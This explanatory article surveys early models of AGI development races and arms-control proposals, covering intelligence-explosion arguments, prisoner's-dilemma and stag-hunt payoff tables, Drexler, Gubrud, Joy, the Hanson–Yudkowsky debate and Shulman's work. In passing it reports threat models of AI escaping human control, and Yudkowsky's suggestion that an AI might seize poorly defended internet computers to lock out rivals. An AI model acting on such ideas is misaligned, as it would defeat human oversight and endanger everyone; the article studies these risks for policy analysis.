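# Early models of AGI development races and arms-control proposals before 2015

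## What an AGI race is and what arms control requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do essentially any intellectual task a human can. In the decades before 2015, when nobody knew how to build such a system, a small group of engineers, philosophers and AI theorists asked what would happen if several teams, companies or states competed to build the first one. They called this a race, or often an arms race, even when the competitors were research teams and nobody was making weapons. In their sense, a competition is a race if being first brings a large advantage.

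Early writers on AGI races mainly feared that competitors would neglect safety to save time. They considered two kinds of remedy. Arms control would set agreed limits on a dangerous technology, with means to check and enforce them. In a joint project, several states or formerly competing teams would run or supervise a single AGI effort together. Whether either remedy could work depends on why the competitors would hurry.

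### Why the first project might win everything

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good explained how machines could outstrip people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be a rapid growth in AI ability, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent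 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Forty-five years later, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three steps. Human-level AI will come; people or machines will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than any human; and this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war or a deliberate ban. By "soon" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" was not an unreasonable guess.

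The argument depends most on its last step, which assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this was the most promising place to attack. Suppose a 10% improvement in one generation of machines produces only a 5% improvement in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21%, too little to be an explosion. Whether an intelligence explosion is plausible is still an open question. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind it are scientifically implausible. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from the empirical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

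A race, though, depends on how far ahead the leader gets, and a process well short of Good's could still produce a large gap. Chalmers quotes a calculation that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems take over the research and run on the hardware they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers says physical limits would stop this at some point. But if a second team followed the same path exactly six months behind the first, the leader's machines would be twice as fast as the rival's after two years and three months. After three years and eleven months, they would be eight times as fast, even though the rival would still be only six months behind.

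Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that a state trailing by only months might be many technological generations behind, and that a gap of many generations is much more likely than a gap of one to let the leader safely disarm its rivals. A lead large enough to dominate all rivals was later called a "decisive strategic advantage", and coming second in a race that produces one may be worth very little.

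This inference requires both a fast intelligence explosion and a rival that cannot catch up by copying. If designs leak, or if ideas spread about as quickly as the leader improves on them, the gap stays small. Shulman and Armstrong therefore treated the balance between a project's internal growth and the spread of technology as something to investigate. It seems fairest to treat "the winner gets everything" as a possibility that the early writers had reason to take seriously, and that they assumed in much of their later reasoning.

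### How competition can lower safety

A large prize gives people a reason to hurry. They would also accept a danger to themselves because the winner keeps most of the benefit of building AGI first, whereas an AGI that escapes human control threatens everyone, including people who had no part in the race. A team that takes a risk therefore gets the whole advantage of taking it but bears only part of the harm. Shulman and Armstrong described this as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party separately leave all of them worse off.

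They added that the problem arises only to the extent that speed trades off against safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. That's plausible, since rivals can catch up while a developer is testing, but it is an assumption about the technology, and before 2015 nobody had an AGI project on which to measure it.

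A small example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Two teams are trying to build AGI, and each must choose to work carefully or hastily. A careful team's AI is always safe. A hasty team always beats a careful one, but its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a safe AI built by the rival at 0.2, and a disaster at 0.

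If both teams are careful, each gets 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.60. A hasty team always beats a careful rival and gets 1 in the 70% of cases without a disaster, so its expected value is 0.70. The careful rival gets 0.2 in those same cases, so its expected value is 0.14. If both teams are hasty, each averages 0.60 in the 70% of cases without a disaster, so its expected value is 0.42. Each cell of the table lists team A's value first.

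| | Team B careful | Team B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A careful** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.70 |
| **Team A hasty** | 0.70, 0.14 | 0.42, 0.42 |

Team A does better by being hasty whether B is careful (0.70 against 0.60) or hasty (0.42 against 0.14). The same reasoning applies to B, so both hurry and end up with 0.42, when they could have had 0.60 by both being careful. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 30%.

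Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by testifying against the other, although both would do better if neither testified than if both did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has one choice that is better for it whatever the other does, but both sides prefer the outcome in which neither makes that choice to the one in which both do. Two hasty teams are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. A team that slowed down by itself would drop from 0.42 to 0.14. Two careful teams are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could move from 0.60 to 0.70 by speeding up. Both teams can therefore sincerely prefer the careful outcome and still fail to reach it.

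The table also leaves out people outside the two teams, who would suffer the disaster too. Because neither team counts their losses, a gamble that looks acceptable to a team may be very bad for the world.

Much of this depends on the invented numbers. If *p* is the chance that a hasty team's AI causes a disaster, and *v* is the value a team places on the rival's safe AI, then against a careful rival haste yields 1 − *p* and care yields (1 + *v*)/2. Haste is therefore better only if *p* is below (1 − *v*)/2, which is 40% when *v* is 0.2. If the teams minded each other's success less, and *v* were 0.8, the threshold would fall to 10%. The result also depends on how often haste wins. If a hasty team beat a careful one only three times in four, haste would have an expected value of 0.575, compared with 0.6 for care, and a team would do better to stay careful as long as its rival did. *Racing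 to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model built from much the same ingredients, in which a team can choose any level of safety between none and complete.

Above the 40% threshold, a team prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, but still prefers to be hasty if its rival is hasty, because a careful team that loses to a hasty one gets the worst result. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to wander off does better to chase a rabbit. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one with both teams careful and one with both hasty. The obstacle to reaching the better one is now distrust of the rival, rather than the temptation to be hasty when the rival is careful.

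Writers still disagree about which of the two games describes an AGI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing, and argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a version in which the alternative to building is that nobody builds. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume instead that exactly one of two countries will certainly build AGI. They find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger,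 countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. These writers disagree less about the logic than about the values in the payoff table, especially how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing.

### What an arms-control agreement contains

Two hasty teams would both gain from an agreement to be careful. To be worth signing, the agreement needs limits on what the parties may do, verification that each party is keeping to them, and enforcement through penalties for any party that breaks them. The best-known agreements of this kind cover nuclear weapons.

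Arms-control limits can be very simple. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them.

Checking that promise takes far more work. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that each state declares the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. The early version of this system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system in response. Baker reports no known major failure of the strongest version.

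Enforcement usually comes later and through other bodies. In December 2006 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, a party to the treaty, after it refused to suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran continued enriching for years.

Better verification reduces the penalty needed to enforce an agreement, as the two-team example shows. Against a careful rival, a team gains 0.10 by cheating (0.70 instead of 0.60). To remove the temptation, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 0.10. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 0.20; if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 1, the full value of winning. This assumes that someone can still penalize a team that has already won, which a decisive strategic advantage would put in doubt.

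In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on a partner it knows to be careful, so a treaty could in principle work without penalties and would depend almost entirely on verification. Poor verification is harmful in either game. Baker points out that it weakens deterrence, makes cheats harder to stop, and gives an honest party a reason to break the agreement first, for fear that the other side is about to.

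### The people who worked on the question

Most of this work took place at three organisations. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom, and its debates about dangerous technologies came before those about AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The circle was small, and the same people often worked with more than one organisation. Carl Shulman, for instance, was a research fellow at MIRI when he contributed to the 2013 race model, which the Oxford institute published. Universities otherwise paid little attention. Chalmers observed in 2010 that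 discussion of the intelligence explosion had largely taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute.

Most of these writers thought AGI was decades away, although they were unsure of their dates. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021, an estimate he later dropped, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040, but thought the chance that it would arrive before 2100 was somewhat more than half. The Singularity Institute wrote that it did not know exactly when the explosion would come and would rather work on making its consequences good. Because AGI was so far off, these writers had no race to observe, and they argued from first principles and from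 the history of other dangerous technologies.

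## First warnings and the dispute over banning the technology, 1986–2008

The early argument about racing to AGI grew out of nanotechnology. Eric Drexler of the Foresight Institute expected people to build "assemblers", molecular machines that would assemble atoms one by one and could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He thought advanced AI would speed up this work. Drexler (1986) warned in *Engines of Creation* that AI systems able to build better AI systems would bring an explosion of capability, and that a state with either technology could multiply its military power very quickly. He then considered possible responses, starting with the most obvious option of stopping development.

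### Why a ban looked hopeless

Drexler argued that a researcher who refuses to do dangerous work changes little, because others carry on. He thought a country that banned the work at home would make matters worse by giving others the lead. A popular movement can halt research only where the public has political power, so in his view the most it could achieve was to put a more repressive state ahead. He allowed that a country might sensibly give up nuclear weapons on its own, because an enemy can't use them to occupy territory or govern people, and the population can still resist. But he thought resistance would fail against a state with advanced AI and nanotechnology, which could rule a conquered people or exterminate them.

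A worldwide ban would avoid this problem, but he thought it almost impossible for two reasons. First, AI development has no natural stopping point. Nuclear weapons need certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets them apart from ordinary industry, but ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits that negotiators would have to ask their countries to give up. Second, AI research is easy to hide. Reactors and weapons systems are large, so inspectors can at least limit the size of a secret force. AI software is intangible, and nobody could be sure that some laboratory, or even a hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough. He did not think military force could impose a ban either, because one power would have to occupy hostile states that had nuclear weapons, and the world would then have to trust the conqueror to restrain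 its own research indefinitely.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would accelerate beyond human control. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that if it could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

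Competition alone doesn't support that conclusion. It explains why a government would want the technology if its rivals were holding back, but not why governments that are all terrified of the technology could not hold back together. In the two-team example above, a team gains by rushing against a careful rival only while the chance of a disaster stays below a threshold, and a terrified government presumably puts the chance above it. Such a government might still go ahead if it could not tell whether its rivals had stopped. The claim that regulation must fail, which Carl Shulman disputed in 2009, therefore depends heavily on Drexler's point about hidden laboratories and intangible software.

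Vinge also thought competition would favour more dangerous designs. Drexler had hoped that people could use superhuman AI safely by confining it or building rules into it. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one. In the two-team example, the careless team's only advantage is that it finishes sooner. In Vinge's argument it also builds the more capable machine, so a careful team would be at a disadvantage even if it finished first. Vinge did not estimate how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability. The argument is strongest where buyers or generals can easily see that one machine is more capable but can't see that it is less safe.

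### A lead large enough to be careful

Drexler had given up on stopping the race and wanted the cooperating democracies to win it. In 1986 they led in computer software and biotechnology. He advised them against an all-out secret effort, because too many people would have to know about it for too many years. The Soviet leadership would find out and fear a decisive weapon, and it might attack while it still could.

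He also doubted that a balance of power would last. During the Cold War a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with advanced AI or fast-replicating assemblers a lag of a single day could be fatal. Joint development with the Soviet bloc would in principle keep the two sides level, and he thought it might be no harder to negotiate than arms control. Engineers on both sides share the language of mathematics and diagrams, and the two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying a ban would also require such constant inspection of each other's laboratories that the two sides would be working as closely as partners anyway. But he objected that equality would not produce stability, because either side could remove the threat to itself by striking first, like one of two gunmen with their weapons drawn.

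His own plan was for the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a leader who feared losing might panic. They would use the time to build what he called active shields, automated defences that could protect people without threatening anyone. If automated systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead would yield a million years' worth of design work on these defences. He thought the institutions in charge should be as open as their mission allowed, should not threaten any government's control of its own territory, and might invite the Soviets to take part.

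The remark about panic is the most durable part of the plan, since it connects the leader's safety precautions with the size of its lead. The rest would have required a great deal of Soviet leaders, who would have had to watch an opponent approach a technology that could disarm them and take its good intentions on trust. Drexler expected them to see no advantage in attacking a strong and unthreatening opponent. Yet he also expected that a leading power unsure of winning an arms race would use its strength to stop its opponents from catching up. A rival who believed both would have good reason to hurry. Any government that trusts itself more than its rivals can also conclude from his advice that it should be the one with the comfortable lead.

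Five years later he described how such a race might go in a popular book written with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. In one scenario from the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, a hostile Europe tries to catch up, and the United States starts late but speeds up. Strategists on all sides play nanotechnology war games and are shaken by how many strategies favour the side with the better technology.

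### How a race between equals could lead to war

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, examined the military side in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference. He complained that American planners imagined future wars in which only the United States had the new weapons, and he wanted to know what would happen between rivals of roughly equal strength.

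The paper contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used *advanced* artificial general intelligence to mean AI that is at least as fast and as complex as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over almost any industrial or military task that requires human intelligence. Such a system must be able to replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it need not copy the brain or be conscious. Later writers have often credited Gubrud with coining the phrase, though he does not present it as his own invention, and it would be very hard to show that nobody had used it before.

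Gubrud borrowed the ideas of arms race instability and crisis instability from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead of a competitor brings a significant advantage. Competitors have less reason to try this if their rivals can match any extra effort and small differences in strength matter little. A crisis is unstable if the side that moves first, by mobilising or attacking, gains a significant advantage in the fighting that follows. Nuclear weapons had eventually produced a stalemate, because each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. Gubrud thought self-replicating production would bring back both kinds of instability.

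If two rivals start with equal stocks of replicating machines that double in a time *τ*, but one starts later by a delay *d*, the first will have 2^(*d*/*τ*) times as many machines as the second while both keep doubling. A delay of one doubling time therefore puts the later side behind two to one. This ratio stays the same as the stocks grow, so the later side can't catch up by doubling at the same rate. Gubrud supposed that replication might take as little as fifteen minutes, in which case an hour's delay, or four doublings, would leave a state behind sixteen to one. He thought even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough to guarantee the success of a surprise attack.

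Doubling stops when materials or energy run out. At fifteen minutes per doubling, one kilogram of machines would become about a billion tonnes in ten hours, which fits Gubrud's guess that rivals might approach the limits within hours. Once the leader reaches its limit, the other side starts to catch up, and if the two have equal resources, it closes the gap in a time equal to its original delay. The leader therefore has an enormous advantage for a short time and knows it will soon lose it. Gubrud described how this might tempt a state with inferior technology or resources to start building first, in secret. Once its enemies noticed, it could feel compelled to strike before its advantage disappeared.

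Even two fully armed and equal rivals would be in danger. Their forces would mingle in the oceans and in Earth orbit, and an attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim's warnings could travel no faster than light. Shorter distances between enemy forces would leave less time for a warning to arrive before the attack. Putting eight times as many machines in a given volume of space halves the average distance between neighbours, so three more doublings in the number of machines would roughly halve the warning time. Missile submarines had helped to keep the Cold War stable because neither side could reliably find them, but Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything so large.

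He thought most of these dangers would follow from AI alone, even if assemblers never worked. The need for people limits how much a country can produce and how fast it can develop weapons. People need rest, make mistakes, and sometimes refuse to fight a senseless war. AI systems that replaced them would have none of these limits, and a new copy of the software would not need twenty years of education. A production system that needs no people can also, in principle, build more of itself, so its capacity could grow by repeated doubling too.

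How closely the two cases resemble each other depends on the doubling time. Gubrud conceded that ordinary factories would replicate much more slowly than molecular machines. If they took six months to double, a rival one doubling behind would still be outmatched two to one, but a rival that started a month late would face an opponent only about 12% stronger. It would have time to notice the gap, and governments would have time to talk. Countries would still have a reason to keep up in the arms race, but the pressure to decide within hours would mostly disappear. AI that also designed new weapons quickly could restore some of that pressure. Gubrud's worst case was AI and molecular manufacturing arriving together, because AI would speed up the design of the machines, and the machines would build vastly more powerful computers.

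Gubrud nevertheless doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead. He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed to be within reach of, say, a five-year effort. Building them early would be so expensive that even a very large budget would buy an advantage of only a few years, and countries without such a budget would not be far behind. A leader would still face nuclear arsenals, which he expected to deter attack until nanotechnology was highly refined. He also doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear power, or that a democracy would start a war without immediate provocation. A state with a sufficient lead could in principle disarm all its rivals, and he called their fear of this the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

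This makes Gubrud's argument more robust than one that assumes a prize for the winner. Even if the intelligence explosion is slow, or designs leak so quickly that nobody stays ahead for long, the rival states in it still have reasons to arm and to strike first. He says little about careless design, however. He mentions that machines might escape human control, but the disaster he describes is a war between states whose machines obey them.

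### What inspectors could check

Gubrud thought critics dismissed arms control too easily. They pictured a ban on using assemblers to make weapons, which looks impossible to verify. He proposed checking the sheer mass of weapons instead, which would be more visible and, he thought, the most threatening feature of the new arms race. States could promise not to build that mass or prepare the factories for it. Under what he called voluntary transparency, each state would allow its treaty partners to keep monitoring equipment on its territory.

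Apart from continued nuclear disarmament, he thought the most important immediate step was a global treaty against space weapons. It would ban putting or testing destructive devices in orbit and targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted governments to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and outer space before the technology made those resources worth fighting over. To live without large arsenals, states would have to give up some sovereignty and accept intrusive verification. In the long run he saw no alternative to an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime, but he wanted countries to remain free to set their own local laws and did not want a world government that could become a tyranny.

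States would find it easier to agree on all this in peacetime than in the middle of a race. But Gubrud noted that arms control has no natural supporters except people who are anxious about war, and they are fewest in quiet periods, when governments could achieve the most. In the paper's abstract, he conceded that such regimes would need unprecedented cooperation and would tend to collapse if nations kept threatening each other with force.

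The doubling argument has a further difficulty. If a cheat's machines double every fifteen minutes and inspectors take an hour to raise the alarm, the honest party starts sixteen to one behind. Counting weapons would be of little use against such a cheat, and inspectors would have to find the replicating machines before anyone switched them on. If AI-run factories double every six months, a cheat gains very little when inspectors take a month to react. Gubrud's scheme therefore suits AI-run industry better than the molecular manufacturing he mainly had in mind. But it would reveal much less about the research that produced a country's AI than about what the country was building with it, so Drexler's hidden laboratory could escape detection.

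### Relinquishment and the reply to it

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the dispute to a wide public in a magazine essay. He wrote about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because each might produce things that copy themselves. He also thought that people might need only knowledge to misuse them, not a mined material like uranium, and anyone can copy knowledge. He rejected the proposal to settle in space, partly because most people would stay behind. He rejected Drexler's active shield because it might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. The only realistic choice he saw was relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies, even if this meant limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

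Joy's main precedent was the unilateral, unconditional American decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning, as he reported it, was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never did the work. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy also thought 2000 was a good time to act. The Manhattan Project's scientists had begun in wartime, against an implacable enemy, whereas habit, desire and the economic system were driving the new technologies. He thought an arms race over them would be very hard to end once it began.

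Joy's example shows only that a state can give up a weapon when it has decided it is safer without it, whatever other states do. Such a state does not need to trust anyone, and nobody has to punish cheats. A government that expects AGI to let it dominate its rivals would be giving up the greatest advantage available, and would fear that a rival might take it. To apply the example to AGI, one would first have to persuade governments that winning the race is not worth much, perhaps because the winner could not control what it had built.

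Joy acknowledged more frankly than many of his critics allowed that verification would be difficult, though he thought the problem could be solved. He said the difficulty grows as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Military and commercial uses of nuclear technology had been fairly easy to separate, and atomic tests left radioactivity that other countries could measure, but the new technologies were commercial from the start. He therefore wanted a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would need new forms of intellectual-property protection so that they could open their work to inspectors without losing their secrets. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at high personal risk.

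The Register (2000), a technology news site, found the intellectual-property idea interesting but doubted, with good reason, that the verification regime was practical. Joy wanted a larger version of the regime for biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

Nanotechnology researchers answered Joy with a version of Drexler's earlier argument that restraint hands the technology to others. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle argued that trying to relinquish molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences. Their conclusion depends mostly on the second reason, since a ban that merely failed would waste some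 effort and leave the world roughly where it was. The world would end up worse off only if the people who obeyed the ban were the ones who would have protected everyone else, and if that protection would have worked. Freitas had concluded that effective defences were feasible but would take significant effort. Joy thought they would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against.

For AGI, the obvious defence is a safe AI powerful enough to stop dangerous ones, and a team can't build that without entering the race. The reply to Joy is convincing against a ban that binds only the scrupulous, but much weaker against an agreement among all the states that could realistically build AGI first, because that would slow the careless too. Even a ban that some developers evaded might be worth having if it allowed more time for safety work. Drexler thought suppression was futile, but even he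 wanted activists to press for selective delay until people had prepared for each threat. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed a plan centred on delay.

### Everyone, a majority or one group

Joy and his critics disagree largely about how many people would have to cooperate. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies into three kinds on this basis. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single defector or small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough determination, talent and money to carry out a specific task. A worldwide ban on AGI is unanimous if one violation is enough to cause a catastrophe, while a project to build a safe AGI first is local.

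Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Even if each group able to build AGI had a 99% chance of respecting a ban, independently of the others, the chance that all of them complied would be about 90% with ten groups, 37% with a hundred, and practically zero with a thousand. But governments can influence both the chance that each group complies and the number of capable groups. Inspections and penalties would make compliance more likely, and if building AGI takes rare skills or very expensive equipment, there may be ten capable groups rather than a thousand. A ban's chance of success therefore depends on how hard AGI is to build, which nobody knew in 2008.

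Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies were possible but slow. People have to spend years building a movement, making it a recognised force in public policy and defeating its opponents, and success depends partly on luck and the public's willingness to listen. He warned that history books tend to describe the movements that had an impact and omit the vast majority that came to nothing. In his view, nobody should attempt such a strategy unless they are willing to devote their life to it, and even one life would not be enough. He concluded that local strategies are ordinarily the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

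That comparison is between the cost of starting one strategy and the cost of completing the other. A hundred million dollars pays for a project that may produce nothing or an unsafe AGI. His warning about history books also applies here, since people remember the small teams that changed the world and forget the others.

Local action also depends on other people more than its name suggests. The careful group has to finish first, so it matters how fast everyone else is working. Its AI then has to protect the world from any dangerous system that somebody builds later. If it can't, all the other groups must still be persuaded not to build one, which makes the strategy unanimous rather than local. If several groups each decide to be the responsible winner, they are racing one another. Yudkowsky's preference for local action makes sense mainly if one team can get far ahead of the others and stay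 there.

### Whether one team could outrun the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was the two men's word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, and then repeat the process with the better versions. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand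 computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never claimed that his team might take over the world, but if a head start in self-improving tools were enough to do that, his team should have come closer than anyone. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer.

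Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when winning once makes it easier to win again, when competitors work longer before anyone compares their results, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when firms need each other's products, share standards, own shares in one another, or can copy what leaks out. He thought leaks had increased over history. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form. The inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage because others could learn from them.

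A simple calculation shows how the number of crucial choices affects the gap between teams. If each team makes a series of equally important design choices and has an even chance of getting each one right, the typical spread between teams is half the average score with four choices. With 10,000 choices it is 1%, because good and bad luck cancel out. A runaway leader is therefore unlikely if AGI requires thousands of small insights, but if it requires three or four large ones, a team could get far ahead by being lucky or clever a few times.

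Hanson noted that with more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two teams scores 67 on average and the other 33. With nine teams, the best two average 90 and 80. The leader's margin over the second-best team shrinks from 33 points to 10, while its margin over the average team grows from 17 to 40. This result depends on the even spread, because adding competitors need not narrow the gap between the top two if a rare success can be enormously better than an ordinary one.

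Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several of his own, including how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, which he called recursivity. He focused mostly on these two and the advantage of earlier wins, and he thought the three explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools were better, but the people using them had the same brains as before, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the designer itself. Yudkowsky also argued that rivals with different values share less, so competing AI projects are less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to show the mouse to fellow scientists. He added that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might be able to keep other AIs out of them.

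Hanson was not sure that he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AI systems should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. The Engelbart case is good evidence against the general idea that a small team with self-improving tools will far outpace everyone else, but it can't settle the point, because in 1968 people still had to do all the thinking. Human evolution, Yudkowsky's favourite example, does involve a change in the brain itself, but it took far longer and there were no laboratories that could copy one another.

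If Hanson was right, a team would lose less by coming second than most writers on AGI races feared, and would have less reason to skip precautions. But a careful team could not protect the world by winning, because its rivals would have systems nearly as powerful. Its precautions would be of limited use unless its rivals took precautions too.

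## Arms control for an intelligence explosion, 2009–2011

If no team can get far ahead, each team's safety depends partly on its rivals' precautions, and an agreement is the natural way to secure them. Drexler, Vinge and Yudkowsky had all dismissed a worldwide ban, but Carl Shulman thought the matter needed more study. His *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) began with a dispute over regulation. Several authors wanted governments to slow AI research so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe. Believers in an intelligence explosion replied that this would fail because countries with different rules compete, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. He was considering software at least as capable as a skilled human, whether designed from scratch or copied from a human brain.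 He thought an intelligence explosion might leave people no time to deliberate at length or supervise it.

Shulman was the only author of the 2009 paper, though some later writers also credit Stuart Armstrong. The confusion probably arose because Armstrong, then at the company InhibOx, co-wrote an extended abstract with Shulman in 2011 for the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to cooperate. They based this on how much a lead is worth, how dangerous AI is to develop, and how well outsiders can check what a country is doing.

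### How much a head start is worth

Shulman and Armstrong worried little about ordinary military uses of AI and more about the speed of research. Drones had become important, but a state with slightly worse drones could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. With advanced AI, however, a government might set up its own version of the Manhattan Project, gain a few months or years of sole access to the technology, and use it to start an intelligence explosion.

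Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes research ten times faster, and that the leading country reaches this point six months before its rival. In those six months, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress. The gap stops growing once the rival's research speeds up too, but by then the six-month lead has become a five-year lead. If research ran a hundred times faster, the lead would be fifty years.

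Shulman and Armstrong looked to nuclear history to judge whether leads of months or years are realistic. The United States first tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Each of these first five nuclear powers was at least three years behind the one before, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a three-year lead would be equivalent to thirty years of normal research.

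The dates probably exaggerate how far apart serious competitors would be. France and China did not begin serious weapons work until the 1950s, so the later gaps partly reflect when each country decided to try. The four years between the American and Soviet tests are a better guide, but AI would be easier to steal than a bomb. A government with a stolen bomb design still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, while one with a stolen, finished AI would need only computers to run it. If spies in the example above delivered the leader's work after a month, the leader could never be more than ten months of ordinary progress ahead. The leader would try to prevent this, and Shulman and Armstrong expected governments to want control of any system that could start an intelligence explosion.

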